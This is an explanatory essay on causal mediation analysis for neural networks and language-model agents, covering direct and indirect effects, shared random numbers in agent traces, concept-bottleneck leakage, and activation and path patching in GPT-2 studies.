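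Suppose a researcher who can't see the coin runs every experiment that sets the lava, the signal or both, with a new coin flip for each run. With lava in view, each agent averages 0.5, whether the researcher leaves the signal alone or sets it to 0 or 1. Without lava, each scores 0. The two agents' results are identical, but their pure direct effects differ as much as possible. If lava is in view and the signal takes its no-lava value, the signal equals the coin, so agent A always scores 1 and agent B always scores 0.

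Robins and Richardson construct a similar case, in which someone who relies on cross-world independence gets the pure direct effect wrong and no experiment on the original variables could reveal the error. They report that critics with a strict view of testability call such estimates unscientific for this reason. Robins and Richardson don't fully agree, because experiments that could check other causal claims may be unethical or impractical, and those experiments also rest on an untestable assumption, that the intervention changes only what it is supposed to change. They also show that the pure direct effect can match the result of a real experiment if the treatment has separable parts that act along different paths.

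### Running the network twice

In Pearl's account, the obstacle with patients is that the same people would have to go through the trial twice, once treated and once untreated. A network can be run twice with the same noise, once with lava and once without. Patching the signal from the run without lava into the run with lava gives Y(o, M(o*)) directly. In the coin example, holding the coin fixed across the two runs gives values of 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B, which no set of single runs could determine.

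This removes the need for cross-world independence, an assumption that fails in many ordinary cases, including when the treatment affects a third variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Networks contain many such variables. For example, an earlier neuron may respond to lava and then feed both the danger signal and the output. In a study of patients, such a variable generally prevents researchers from calculating the natural effects from their data. In the second run of a network, however, the neuron responds to the lava as usual, and any influence it has on the score without passing through M counts as part of the direct path.

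The reply is limited because the network may never enter the mixed state by itself, which raises the same doubt as running it on lava with no glow. Also, if part of the path from observation to outcome goes through a person who answers the agent's email, the researcher can't rerun that part, so the earlier objection still fully applies.

### Reusing random numbers

Language models add another complication because they usually sample their words at random. Suppose the language-model version of the lava agent writes "the path looks dangerous" in one run and "the path looks safe" in another. To attribute the difference to lava, the researcher must rule out sampling as the cause.

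*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, draft of September 2026) works through this problem for agents that decide through a series of model calls, searches and other steps. After changing one step, a researcher can let later steps draw fresh random numbers or make them reuse the recorded ones. Statisticians call the second method common random numbers, and researchers usually attempt it by sharing a random seed between runs.

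Mahale compares the two methods on an invented chain of four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. The first and third steps are coin flips that affect nothing. The second step, a retrieval, is also a coin flip. The fourth, a tool call, copies the retrieval's value with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is half the retrieval plus half the tool call. In the recorded run, the retrieval, the tool call and the outcome were all 1.

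With fresh random numbers, redrawing the useless first step appears to lower the outcome by 0.5 on average, as much as redrawing the retrieval does. This is because redrawing the first step also redraws everything after it, including the retrieval, which happened to be 1 in the recorded run. With the recorded random numbers, the first step's effect is exactly 0 and the retrieval's is still −0.5.

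To isolate the retrieval's direct effect, Mahale redraws the retrieval while holding the tool call fixed at its recorded value of 1. The average outcome is then 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. Subtracting this from the total effect of −0.5 leaves a mediated effect of −0.25.

Because this mediated effect is defined as a remainder, the two parts always add up to the total. An earlier version of Mahale's paper reported that they did so to within 5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷. The draft no longer uses this figure as a check, because it measures only the rounding error in a computer's subtraction. Comparing the result with a hand calculation is a check that could have failed. The tool call carries half the weight in this chain, so the mediated effect should be half the total, which matches the computed result.

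The same warning applies to the lava table. Subtracting the pure direct effect from the total effect gives 4 − 1 = 3, which is the total indirect effect, including the interaction. This calculation doesn't use the 0.5 in the top-right cell. The researcher can't tell whether the 3 points come from the signal alone or mostly from its interaction with the lava without also patching the high signal into a run without lava.

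Several of Mahale's other results make single numbers hard to interpret:

- An effect of exactly zero doesn't prove that a step does nothing. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval. If the recorded run is one of these, changing the retrieval moves the two halves of the outcome in opposite directions and they cancel. The total effect is 0, although the direct effect has a size of 0.25.
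- The share mediated can exceed 100%. In a variant where the two paths oppose each other, the total effect is 0.30, the direct effect is −0.10 and the remainder is 0.40, a share of 133%. Mahale leaves the share undefined in such cases.
- Pinning a later step can create an unlikely sequence. When the redrawn retrieval changes to 0, the pinned tool call is one that the agent would have made only a tenth of the time.

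Sharing random numbers is also harder than setting a seed. A common way to sample a word is to lay the probabilities of all words end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick the word where a random number lands. If lava in the prompt slightly changes the probability of an early word on the line, every later boundary moves, and the same random number may pick a different word. In one simulation with 32 possible words and moderately different probabilities, this method chose the same word in both runs 41% of the time. The best possible method, which needs both sets of probabilities at each draw, did so 82% of the time.

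Even without deliberate randomness, repeat runs may differ. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a model that always picked its most probable word gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests. The answers differed because of how the server grouped requests, and the differences disappeared when the engineers corrected for it. Mahale's own results all come from invented chains and probabilities, since the planned experiment on a live system did not take place.

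Matching random numbers matters most for explaining one recorded run. An average over many samples from the same pair of prompts is easier. Suppose the agent writes some reasoning m, and its score is then a fixed function of the prompt and that text. The average pure direct effect is

Σₘ [Y(o, m) − Y(o*, m)] × P(m given do(o*))

The researcher can sample reasoning from the prompt without lava, score each text under both prompts and average the differences. This doesn't require knowing what the model would have written with lava and the same random draws, but the samples do have to come from the prompt without lava.

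### Drawing the mediator from a population

Randomised interventional effects relax that last requirement. They replace the mediator value that an individual case would produce with a random draw from many cases. Let G(o) be a draw from the distribution of M under observation o, among cases that share certain recorded background features. The direct and indirect effects are then

E[Y(o, G(o*))] − E[Y(o*, G(o*))]

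E[Y(o, G(o))] − E[Y(o, G(o*))]

where E is the average over cases. Their appeal in medicine is that they need no cross-world independence. Researchers could in principle assign a treatment, then assign each person a mediator value at random from a known distribution. The price is that individual differences disappear. The two agents with the hidden coin both have a randomised direct effect of 0.5, although their pure direct effects are 1 and 0. The two parts also don't generally add up to the ordinary total effect, only to a version of it in which the mediator is random as well.

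Miles's main criticism is that the randomised indirect effect can fail what he calls the sharp null criterion, which says that a measure of the indirect effect should be zero if changing the exposure never changes anyone's outcome through the mediator. The pure and total indirect effects meet this criterion.

A language-model agent might be given two kinds of prompt, in equal numbers. In the first kind, the danger signal M copies the observation O, but the agent ignores M and never turns right. In the second kind, M stays at 0 whatever the observation, and the agent would turn right exactly when M was 1. Lava changes the signal only in the first kind of prompt, and the signal changes the action only in the second, so no prompt has a mediated effect.

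We now draw M from all prompts together. With lava, M is 1 in half of them, so the draw is 1 with probability 0.5; without lava, it is always 0. The draw doesn't change the agent's action in prompts of the first kind. In prompts of the second kind, the agent turns right half the time when the draw comes from the lava distribution and never when it comes from the no-lava distribution. Averaged over both kinds, the randomised indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

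Miles's own counterexample has the same structure, and its effect can be arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25. VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated such cases in 2017 but considered them extremely unusual, because the people whose mediator responds to the exposure must be entirely different from the people whose outcome responds to the mediator. It may be fair to assume that such cases are unusual among patients, but the assumption seems less safe for a network that handles many kinds of prompt, since one neuron might track lava in a maze and affect the output only in some other task.

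Miles proves that if a complete lack of overlap is ruled out, the randomised effect is zero when there is no indirect effect, but it can still have the wrong sign. Suppose that in 10% of prompts, the signal copies the observation and raises the chance of a right turn from 0 to 1. In another 45%, the signal copies the observation and the agent ignores the signal. In the last 45%, the signal stays at 0, and the agent would stop turning right if the signal rose to 1. Lava never lowers the chance of a right turn through the signal, and the average mediated effect is 0.1, but the randomised effect is 0.55 × 0.1 − 0.55 × 0.45, or about −0.19.

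Drawing M only from prompts of the same kind fixes both examples, provided the researcher knows the kinds and the lava doesn't affect which kind a prompt belongs to. If the observation does change the grouping variable, Miles finds that two natural ways of drawing within groups still fail. Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, accepts the criticism and proposes sending random values along selected arrows of the causal diagram while leaving the variables unchanged. The resulting measures are zero whenever no mechanism operates along the path being measured.

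### When random draws are still useful

A randomised effect still correctly predicts what would happen if someone assigned mediator values at random. Miles uses the example of a study of HIV patients in Nigeria that compared two drug regimens, with adherence (how reliably patients took their pills) as the mediator. The estimated indirect effect on the risk of treatment failure was 0.0014, which was not statistically significant. If that were the true randomised effect and everyone received the first regimen, the risk would be 0.14 percentage points higher with adherence drawn at random from that regimen's distribution than from the other's. Without further assumptions, this would not show that adherence mediated the effect for even one patient.

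People sometimes want that prediction. Researchers who study health inequalities may ask how much outcomes in a disadvantaged group would improve if its distribution of some intermediate factor, such as income, matched that of a better-off group. A developer who plans to replace an agent's danger signal, or its written reasoning, with values from a common pool would want a similar prediction. The randomised effect also equals the total indirect effect if the exposure and the mediator do not interact, on average.

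Interpretability researchers use a similar operation called resample ablation, which replaces an internal value with the one recorded on a randomly chosen input. Causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about a network, chooses only among inputs that are interchangeable under the hypothesis, much like drawing within groups. Randomised interventional effects differ from both methods in that they compare draws from two specified distributions. But if the replacement values come from a mixed set of prompts, the output can change for the same reason that the 0.25 arose, which is that the network would not have produced the inserted values on that prompt.

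Resampling has an advantage over mean ablation, which replaces a value with its average and so can use a value the network never produces. For example, a danger signal that is always 0 or 1 might average 0.5. Mahale rejects removing steps from an agent for a similar reason and resamples them instead. But if a step always gives the same result in its context, resampling it changes nothing, however important the step is. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the resampled value differs from the original.

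With several mediators, the estimated effects also depend on whether the researcher draws the mediators' values together or separately. *Nonparametric inference for interventional effects with multiple mediators* (Benkeser, 2020) divides a total effect into a direct effect, an effect through each of two mediators, and a term that arises because drawing the mediators separately breaks the relationship between them. Suppose two neurons in the lava agent are always both 0 or both 1, each equally often, and the network behaves oddly when they differ. Resampling both from the same run would keep them equal, but resampling them separately would make them differ half the time.

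## Removing the direct path from observation to action

Suppose an engineer rewires the lava agent so that the part choosing the action receives the danger signal and nothing else. The structural equations become

M = m(O, U1)

A = a(M, U2)

The observation O no longer appears in the second equation, so it can change the action only by changing M. Statisticians call this full mediation. Suppose the observation changes from o* to o in a single run while the noise terms U1 and U2 stay fixed. If M has the same value under both observations, the second equation has the same inputs and returns the same action.

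### What follows from the cut

The proof works run by run, however the noise behaves. If U2 is also independent of O and U1, so that M and the action have no other shared cause, four more results follow:

- The observation's effect is a chain of two effects: P(A given do(O = o)) = Σₘ P(m given do(O = o)) × P(A given do(M = m)). The observation sets the odds of each value of M, and the value of M sets the odds of each action.
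- Among runs with the same M, the action is independent of the observation. The only thing that still varies the action in such a group is U2, which is unrelated to O.
- P(A given M = m) equals P(A given do(M = m)), so watching M gives the same answer as setting it.
- O and A share no more information than O and M do. Information here means mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other.

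For example, let lava appear in half of all runs and let M copy O with probability 0.9. The agent turns right with probability 0.8 when M is 1 and 0.1 when M is 0. With lava, the chance of a right turn is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Without lava, it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. The difference of 0.56 is the lava's effect on M (0.8) times M's effect on the action (0.7). O and M share about 0.53 bits of information, while O and A share about 0.24. The agent turns right in 80% of runs where M is 1, whether M took that value on its own or a researcher set it.

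### How the premises can fail

Cutting every route is harder if the agent has a memory. Suppose the engineer disconnects the current image from the part that picks the action but leaves a memory of the previous image connected. The danger signal is broken and always 0, and the agent turns right if its memory contains lava. Lava then changes the agent's action without changing M. A language-model agent has the same problem if someone deletes a web page from its prompt but leaves a log that quotes the page. The agent's position can also act as a memory, as it did for the agent that followed a wall to keep track of a cue.

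A shared cause of M and the action creates a different problem. Suppose the program flips a coin in each run. M is 1 when exactly one of the lava and the coin is 1, and the agent turns right when exactly one of M and the coin is 1. The two uses of the coin cancel out, so the agent turns right exactly when there is lava.

Within each run, lava still changes the action only by changing M. But M is 1 half the time with or without lava, so M gives no information about O to someone who doesn't know the coin, while the action gives one full bit. Forcing M to either value produces a right turn half the time, so the chain formula predicts a right turn in half the runs with lava, when in fact all of them end in a right turn.

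In this example, observing M happens to give the same result as setting it. The results differ in the earlier example, where a red carpet raises the danger signal and also makes the agent turn right. In that example, the agent turns right in two-thirds of the runs with a high signal, but in half of the runs in which someone forces the signal high.

### Feeding the direct path a reference value

Most trained networks have a direct path, and no single wire that an engineer could unplug. Pearl proposed changing what the mechanism for the score receives. In the equation Y = y(O, M, U2), he replaces O with the reference observation o*, while M goes on responding to the actual observation:

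Y = y(o*, M, U2)

He calls this deactivating a path. The total effect of the observation in this modified model is Y(o*, M(o)) − Y(o*, M(o*)), which is the pure indirect effect in the original model.

Pearl gives examples of people removing a direct path outside a computer. If the law forbids employers to ask applicants' gender, and nothing else reveals it, any remaining effect of gender on hiring must pass through qualifications. A firm can also bluff a competitor by letting it believe the firm has made a decision, while secretly telling its own staff to ignore the decision. The decision then affects the firm only through the competitor's reaction.

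The method also works for longer routes. Suppose an early neuron Z responds to lava and feeds both the danger signal M and the score Y, and M also receives the image O directly. To isolate the route from O through Z and M to Y, M must receive the new value of Z but the old image, and Y must receive the resulting value of M but the old value of Z. Z therefore needs two values at once. Pearl notes that data on such variables generally can't reveal this effect, even when all the noise terms are independent. In a network, the researcher can measure it by storing both values of Z and sending each one where it is needed.

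### Splitting the observation in two

In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021) describe the cut as an ordinary intervention on part of the treatment. They return to the trial of giving up smoking, with high blood pressure as the mediator and a heart attack as the outcome. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure, and the other components of a cigarette don't affect blood pressure. Someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes would then have a non-smoker's blood pressure and a smoker's exposure to the other components, which is the mixed state that no experiment on smoking and blood pressure could produce.

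In the existing data, each person gets both components or neither. If blood pressure and heart attacks also have no hidden common cause, the expected rate of heart attacks on nicotine-free cigarettes is

Σₘ E[Y given smoker, M = m] × P(M = m given non-smoker)

Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, a trial can test this prediction. If researchers can control nicotine and the other components separately, the trial could have four groups that receive only nicotine, only the other components, both or neither.

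Robins and colleagues use two imagined studies of river blindness to show how a hidden common cause can make the calculation wrong. One is a trial that assigns the drug ivermectin at random and gives participants access to a clinic. In the other, people decide for themselves whether to buy ivermectin and have no clinic. The drug can harm eyesight by provoking an immune reaction, which the clinic treats with immune suppressants. People who readily accept medical care are more likely both to buy ivermectin outside the trial and to accept suppressants in it.

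Within each study, this willingness affects only one of the two treatments, so a researcher who checks either study finds no confounding. But it affects both in the mixed case, where people choose ivermectin for themselves and also have a clinic, so the formula gives the wrong answer. Experiments that set only trial membership and ivermectin would not reveal the error, but opening clinics outside the trial could.

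The split also has to be real. Robins and colleagues point out that anyone can invent two variables that both equal smoking status. The recorded data will automatically satisfy the required independences, but this proves nothing about what would happen if the two variables differed.

Many treatments may have no separable parts. *Does causal mediation analysis need to have an interventionist interpretation?*, a post on the website of Cambridge's Statistical Laboratory, describes an imaginary disease caused by a single mutation. A scientist finds that the mutation has little effect through one protein and a larger effect through another, then designs a drug that successfully blocks the second route. The scientist didn't need to split the mutation, and couldn't have. According to the post, scientists in this position are thinking about intervening on the arrow from the mutation to the protein.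 The example is hypothetical, but it suggests that a mediation analysis can be useful without a separable treatment.

A follow-up post, *Bounding the approximate interventionist direct effect using causal mediation analysis*, offers a partial substitute. If the direct path runs through a hidden yes-or-no variable that follows the treatment imperfectly and is independent of the mediator given the treatment, the usual estimate of the direct effect understates the hidden variable's effect. For example, if the treatment raises the probability of "yes" from 0.1 to 0.9 and the usual estimate is 0.2, the hidden variable's effect is 0.2/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25.

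A network's input is much easier to split than a mutation, because a program can copy it. The researcher can send an image with lava to the components that compute the danger signal and an image without lava to everything else. The four combinations of images produce the four scores in the lava table, so the researcher doesn't have to calculate the mixed scores from the ordinary ones. If a language-model agent uses one call to assess the danger and another to pick a move, a developer could do the same by giving the two calls different text descriptions.

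A component that affects the score both through the danger signal and directly complicates the split. Suppose an early neuron L copies O, the danger signal M copies L, and the score is L + 2M, so the total effect of lava is 3. The signal's side of the split appears to carry all 3 points if L receives the image with lava, and none if L receives the image without it. The pure indirect effect is 2, which the researcher gets by computing L twice, with lava for M and without lava for the score. Robins and colleagues describe a similar choice for smoking, where the formula depends on whether nicotine or the other components of cigarettes affect a shared intermediate variable. If both do, data on ordinary smokers and non-smokers can't determine the effect.

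### What the cut leaves out

After the direct path is cut, the danger signal carries all of the observation's remaining effect on the action. This would be true of any network, so it doesn't show that the signal carried the whole effect before the cut. In the lava table, freezing the direct input at "no lava" reduces the observation's effect from 4 to 0.5.

Two simple rules show how much the cut network can differ from the original. In both, M copies O and the reference observation is 0.

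Under the first rule, the agent turns right if there is lava or the signal is high (Y = O or M). With the direct input frozen at 0, the rule reduces to Y = M, and lava still changes the output from 0 to 1. This makes the whole effect appear to go through the signal, even though switching the signal off in the intact network with lava in view changes nothing, because the direct input alone is enough to make the agent turn right.

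Under the second rule, the agent turns right only if there is lava and the signal is high (Y = O and M). Freezing the direct input at 0 makes the output 0 whatever the signal's value, so the signal seems to have no effect. In the intact network, however, switching off the signal when there is lava stops the agent from turning. Pearl's example of a drug that works only with aspirin follows the same rule, since aspirin does nothing without the drug.

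Freezing the direct input at "lava" instead reverses both results, because it measures the total indirect effect:

| Rule for the score | Effect through M, direct input frozen at no lava | Effect through M, direct input frozen at lava |
|---|---|---|
| O or M | 1 | 0 |
| O and M | 0 | 1 |
| The lava table | 0.5 | 3 |

A developer who ran only the first version of the cut on the second rule might conclude that the danger signal is useless and delete it, and the agent would then walk into lava. Running both versions takes little effort and would prevent this mistake.

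### Freezing, withholding and retraining

Freezing the direct input keeps the trained weights and sets the direct path to a chosen reference value. A developer can instead withhold the observation when the agent chooses an action, for instance by deleting a web page from the prompt once the model has written its notes. This also tests the original network, but a missing page is a different input from a page that doesn't mention lava. The model might output a request for the page or act more cautiously because it is missing. The result matches the pure indirect effect only if the network responds to the missing page as it would to the reference page.

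Training a new network with a bottleneck removes the direct path but also changes the weights. Suppose the original agent did not use its danger signal and turned right in direct response to red pixels. A new agent whose action depends only on the signal has to learn to use it, and may avoid lava just as well. Its success would show that the task can be done through a danger signal, but not that the original agent did it that way.

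In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) design language-model agents in which the language model never receives the log of past actions and observations. It instead receives fixed instructions and a probability for each possible hidden state of the world. A separate program, the engine, maintains these probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule after each action and observation, using a model of the environment that someone has to supply.

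One of their axioms requires the model's choice to depend on the history only through this belief. Two histories that lead to the same belief must then give the same probabilities for every action. This is the second of the four results above, with the history in place of O. Chattopadhayay and Halder say that their guarantee no longer holds if the model sees the raw log. A hidden memory could have the same effect, so they rebuild the prompt at every step and reset any chat service that stores earlier turns.

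Their theorem shows only that the agent's expected reward is the same whether we analyse it in terms of histories or beliefs. This is weaker than their description of the combined agent as inheriting the optimality guarantees of classical planning theory, because a model that chooses badly from the belief will still do badly.

In the first test, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and correctly locates the tiger 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. With the engine, GPT-4o opened the safe door in 38 of 40 episodes and listened 1.45 times on average. Given only the latest observation, it succeeded in 32 of 40, and it did no better when it kept a belief in its own words. In both of those versions, it opened a door immediately. The result is promising but fragile, since the standard engine succeeded in only 21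 of 25 episodes (84%) in a separate set of runs.

This test also doesn't isolate the effect of removing the direct path, because neither comparison agent saw both the computed belief and the raw history. Chattopadhayay and Halder designed an experiment that would add the last five actions and observations to the belief prompt, but they didn't run it.

One test, in a simulated network attack, compared the model's choices after different histories that should lead to the same belief. The choices differed more when the model kept its belief in words than when it used the engine. But they differed least for the agent that saw only the latest observation, so consistent choices are not evidence that an agent uses a belief.

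### When the bottleneck carries more than its label

Concept bottleneck models lack the direct path from the start of training. For example, one network predicts concepts such as black wings or medium size from an image of a bird, and a second network predicts the species from those concepts alone. A person can check the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong.

The mediation argument applies fully to these models, since the image can change the predicted species only by changing the numbers in the bottleneck. But those numbers may carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage. For example, a person would read danger signals of 0.83 and 0.84 as "dangerous", but the network could use the second decimal to record which side the lava is on.

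In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a dataset of handwritten digits, then trained a bottleneck with just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so they should not have helped to tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network used the bottleneck to do this with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The bottleneck held probabilities that varied with how closely each image resembled a 4 or a 5.

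Training didn't reward the first network for passing on this information, because Mahinpei and colleagues trained it before they introduced the task. Training both networks together does reward it. In another experiment, the label depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts, but the bottleneck had only two of them. A network that used the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, so it must have passed on the missing concept as well. Adding a spare, unlabelled unit didn't solve the problem, because the unit didn't consistently match the missing concept and sometimes carried information about the other two.

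Researchers measure leakage in several ways:

- Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare the information that a predicted concept shares with the label to the information that the true concept shares with it. They also measure how much extra information predicted concepts share with one another.
- *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures what the probabilities add about the label once the yes-or-no values are known.
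- *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts only accuracy above the best that anyone could achieve with the true concepts. A model can leak and still fall below that ceiling, in which case its score is zero.

According to Parisini and colleagues, a bottleneck can't leak if it passes on only yes-or-no values and the two networks are trained separately on true labels. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect. The two positions seem compatible, because separate training also helps prevent leakage. A concept predictor's mistakes may reveal something about the image, but a second network trained only on true concepts can't have learned what those mistakes mean.

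Leakage matters most when someone tries to correct a concept. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may encode that information in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to grade.

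A model can have a low leakage score even when the direct path is open. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage, the extra information that concepts carry about the label, for four designs, each trained once. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer representations of each concept scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its predictions don't depend on extra information in the concepts.

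### Side channels and what they restore

Some engineers deliberately reopen the direct path by adding a side channel, a set of unlabelled units that carry information from the image to the second network alongside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that this is often the right choice, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete.

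One test of the idea used a bird-species task with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.61% of the birds correctly, while one with 500 extra units identified 73.31%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well. The larger model also had higher average accuracy as someone corrected more of the concepts. However, its response to corrections depended on extra training in which it named the species with all 22 concepts set to their true values. Without such training, some models with leakage barely responded to corrections.

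Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies information the concepts leave out and keeps the information about each concept in a separate part, which a person can correct without disturbing the rest. As evidence that his larger model used concepts sensibly, he compared the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, compared with 2.01 without the extra training. Two models without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45.

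These results are good evidence that leakage doesn't always prevent useful corrections, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the larger model's choices. With enough concepts corrected, the larger model was more accurate than the smaller model was with all 22 correct, so it was using something else about the image. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user can't fully reconstruct the larger model's reasoning from the concepts, but says the same is true of any model with an incomplete list. That seems to confuse explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why a model made its prediction. A model without leakage may fail to explain the species, but its prediction still depends only on the 22 concepts.

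The gain of about 26 percentage points doesn't show how much of a given image's influence goes through the side channel. Accuracy measures how often the answer is right, and the same image could affect the answer by both routes. To separate the two routes, a researcher could hold the side channel's 500 units at the values they had for a reference image and let only the 22 concepts change.

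## What activation patching measures

For the lava agent, activation patching has four steps:

1. Run the network on the view without lava, and record the danger signal (0) and the score for turning right (0).
2. Run it on the view with lava, and record both again (1 and 4).
3. Run one of the two views a second time, but overwrite the danger signal with the value from the other view and let the rest of the computation proceed.
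4. Compare the new score with that view's ordinary score.

The view chosen in step 3 determines which effect the experiment measures. Patching the lava value of the signal into the run without lava gives the pure indirect effect (0.5), and patching the no-lava value into the run with lava gives the total indirect effect (3).

Interpretability researchers often call the new input "clean" and the reference input "corrupted". They also use "denoising" for patching into the reference run and "noising" for patching into the new run.

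### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues popularised the approach in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which traced gender bias through GPT-2, a family of language models OpenAI released in 2019. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. Vig and colleagues measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

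The experiment measured a neuron's indirect effect by leaving "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to the value it takes when "man" replaces "nurse". Because this patches a new value into the reference run, it measures the pure indirect effect. The experiment used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions.

One experiment on attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and patched each head's attention weights, which determine how much the head draws on each earlier word. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 well-chosen heads had as much effect as patching all 144.

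The heads' direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the network is highly non-linear. To check for interaction, they plotted the pure indirect effect against the total indirect effect for every head and example. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and accounted for 78% of the variation, so the two effects nearly agreed overall, with some scatter.

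For neurons, unlike heads, the separate effects added up to far less than the joint effect. In GPT-2 small, the effects of patching neurons separately summed to 4.0, but patching all of them together had an effect of 112.3. The latter is the total effect, because patching every neuron gives the same output as changing the word.

### The way round every component

Suppose the danger signal is the output of one attention head in layer 5 of a transformer. Information about the lava also reaches layer 6 through the other layer-5 heads and through what earlier layers added to the residual stream. Patching the head changes only its own contribution to the stream. Information can therefore bypass any head, regardless of what the network has learned.

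Path patching lets a researcher change one route at a time. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a network of two blocks, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

A = f₀(x) + x

output = f₁(A) + A

The input x can reach the output through neither block, through f₀ alone, through f₁ alone, or through f₀ and then f₁. Patching f₀ changes A, which affects the output both directly and through f₁. To separate these routes, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy every shared part until each path has its own copy of the input:

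output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Using the same image in all four places gives the ordinary output. Putting a different image in x₃ alone changes only the path that runs through both blocks. The number of paths doubles with each added block, so in practice researchers test a hypothesis about which paths matter.

One such test concerned how a small transformer continues a repeated phrase. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a language model can complete the name by copying what followed the earlier "N". A simple explanation involves only two attention heads. One marks each token with the token before it, and the other uses these marks to find what to copy.

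Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues left the paths in this simple explanation intact and fed other text to the remaining paths into the copying heads. The explanation scored 28.2%, on a scale where 0% means doing no better than treating those heads as irrelevant. Adding more paths raised the score to 73.5%. Some of the added paths were needed because one copying head also raises the probability of earlier words that tend to recur, whatever came before them.

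In the two-block network, f₀ feeds f₁ but also reaches the output without it. This makes f₀ a recanting witness for the effect that runs through f₀ and then f₁, meaning that it lies both on the path of interest and on a route around the mediator. To isolate that effect, f₀ would need one value on the path and a different value on the other route, like a witness who changes their story. The idea comes from *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005), which worked out when experiments can recover the effect along chosen paths. Ordinary experiments can't recover it when there is a recanting witness.

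Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component of a transformer. Because a researcher can store both values, patching into the reference run still isolates the effect through the component, with everything on the bypass held at its reference value. Their proof shows this, although they see the recanting witness as a reason to suspect that patching doesn't isolate a component's own effect. The remaining difficulty is that the component's effect may depend on what the bypass carries.

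### How large the interaction can be

This dependence is the interaction (2.5 in the lava table). Vaidvanathan and colleagues measure it for each component by subtracting the pure indirect effect from the total indirect effect. They call the total indirect effect the "natural indirect effect", but Vig and colleagues use that name for the pure one. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, patching into the new run is now the default, so most published scores include the interaction.

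They also prove a formula for its size:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (maximum curvature)

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B is the change in what bypasses it. H̄ is a table of second derivatives averaged over the region between the four runs. These derivatives measure how sharply the score curves as the residual stream changes. The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass doesn't change, or if the score is a linear function of the stream.

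The lava table fits the formula Y = O + 0.5M + 2.5 × O × M, in which only the last term is nonlinear. O and M both change by 1, so the interaction is 2.5. If a milder change in the view moved each by only 0.5, the pure indirect effect would halve to 0.25, but the interaction would fall to a quarter of its size, 0.625. The two directions of patching therefore tend to agree better when the two inputs are alike. Vaidvanathan and colleagues give this explanation for the near-agreement in the earlier gender-bias experiment, where the sentences differed only in "she" and "he".

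They then ranked the attention heads of several models by each kind of indirect effect and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For GPT-2 small, the results were:

| Task | Difference between the two prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word is singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects | The names swap places | 0.919 |
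| Gender bias | A word associated with gender | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | The starting year's last two digits become 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects | New names replace all the old ones | 0.509 |

The correlation fell to 0.15 for indirect objects in GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 for later years in GPT-2 XL. In these two cases, the direction of patching almost completely changes which heads look important. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to how similar the prompts are. But the prompts about years differ in only two digits, so a small edit to the text does not guarantee a small interaction. The size of the interaction depends on how far the activations move and how nonlinear the later computation is.

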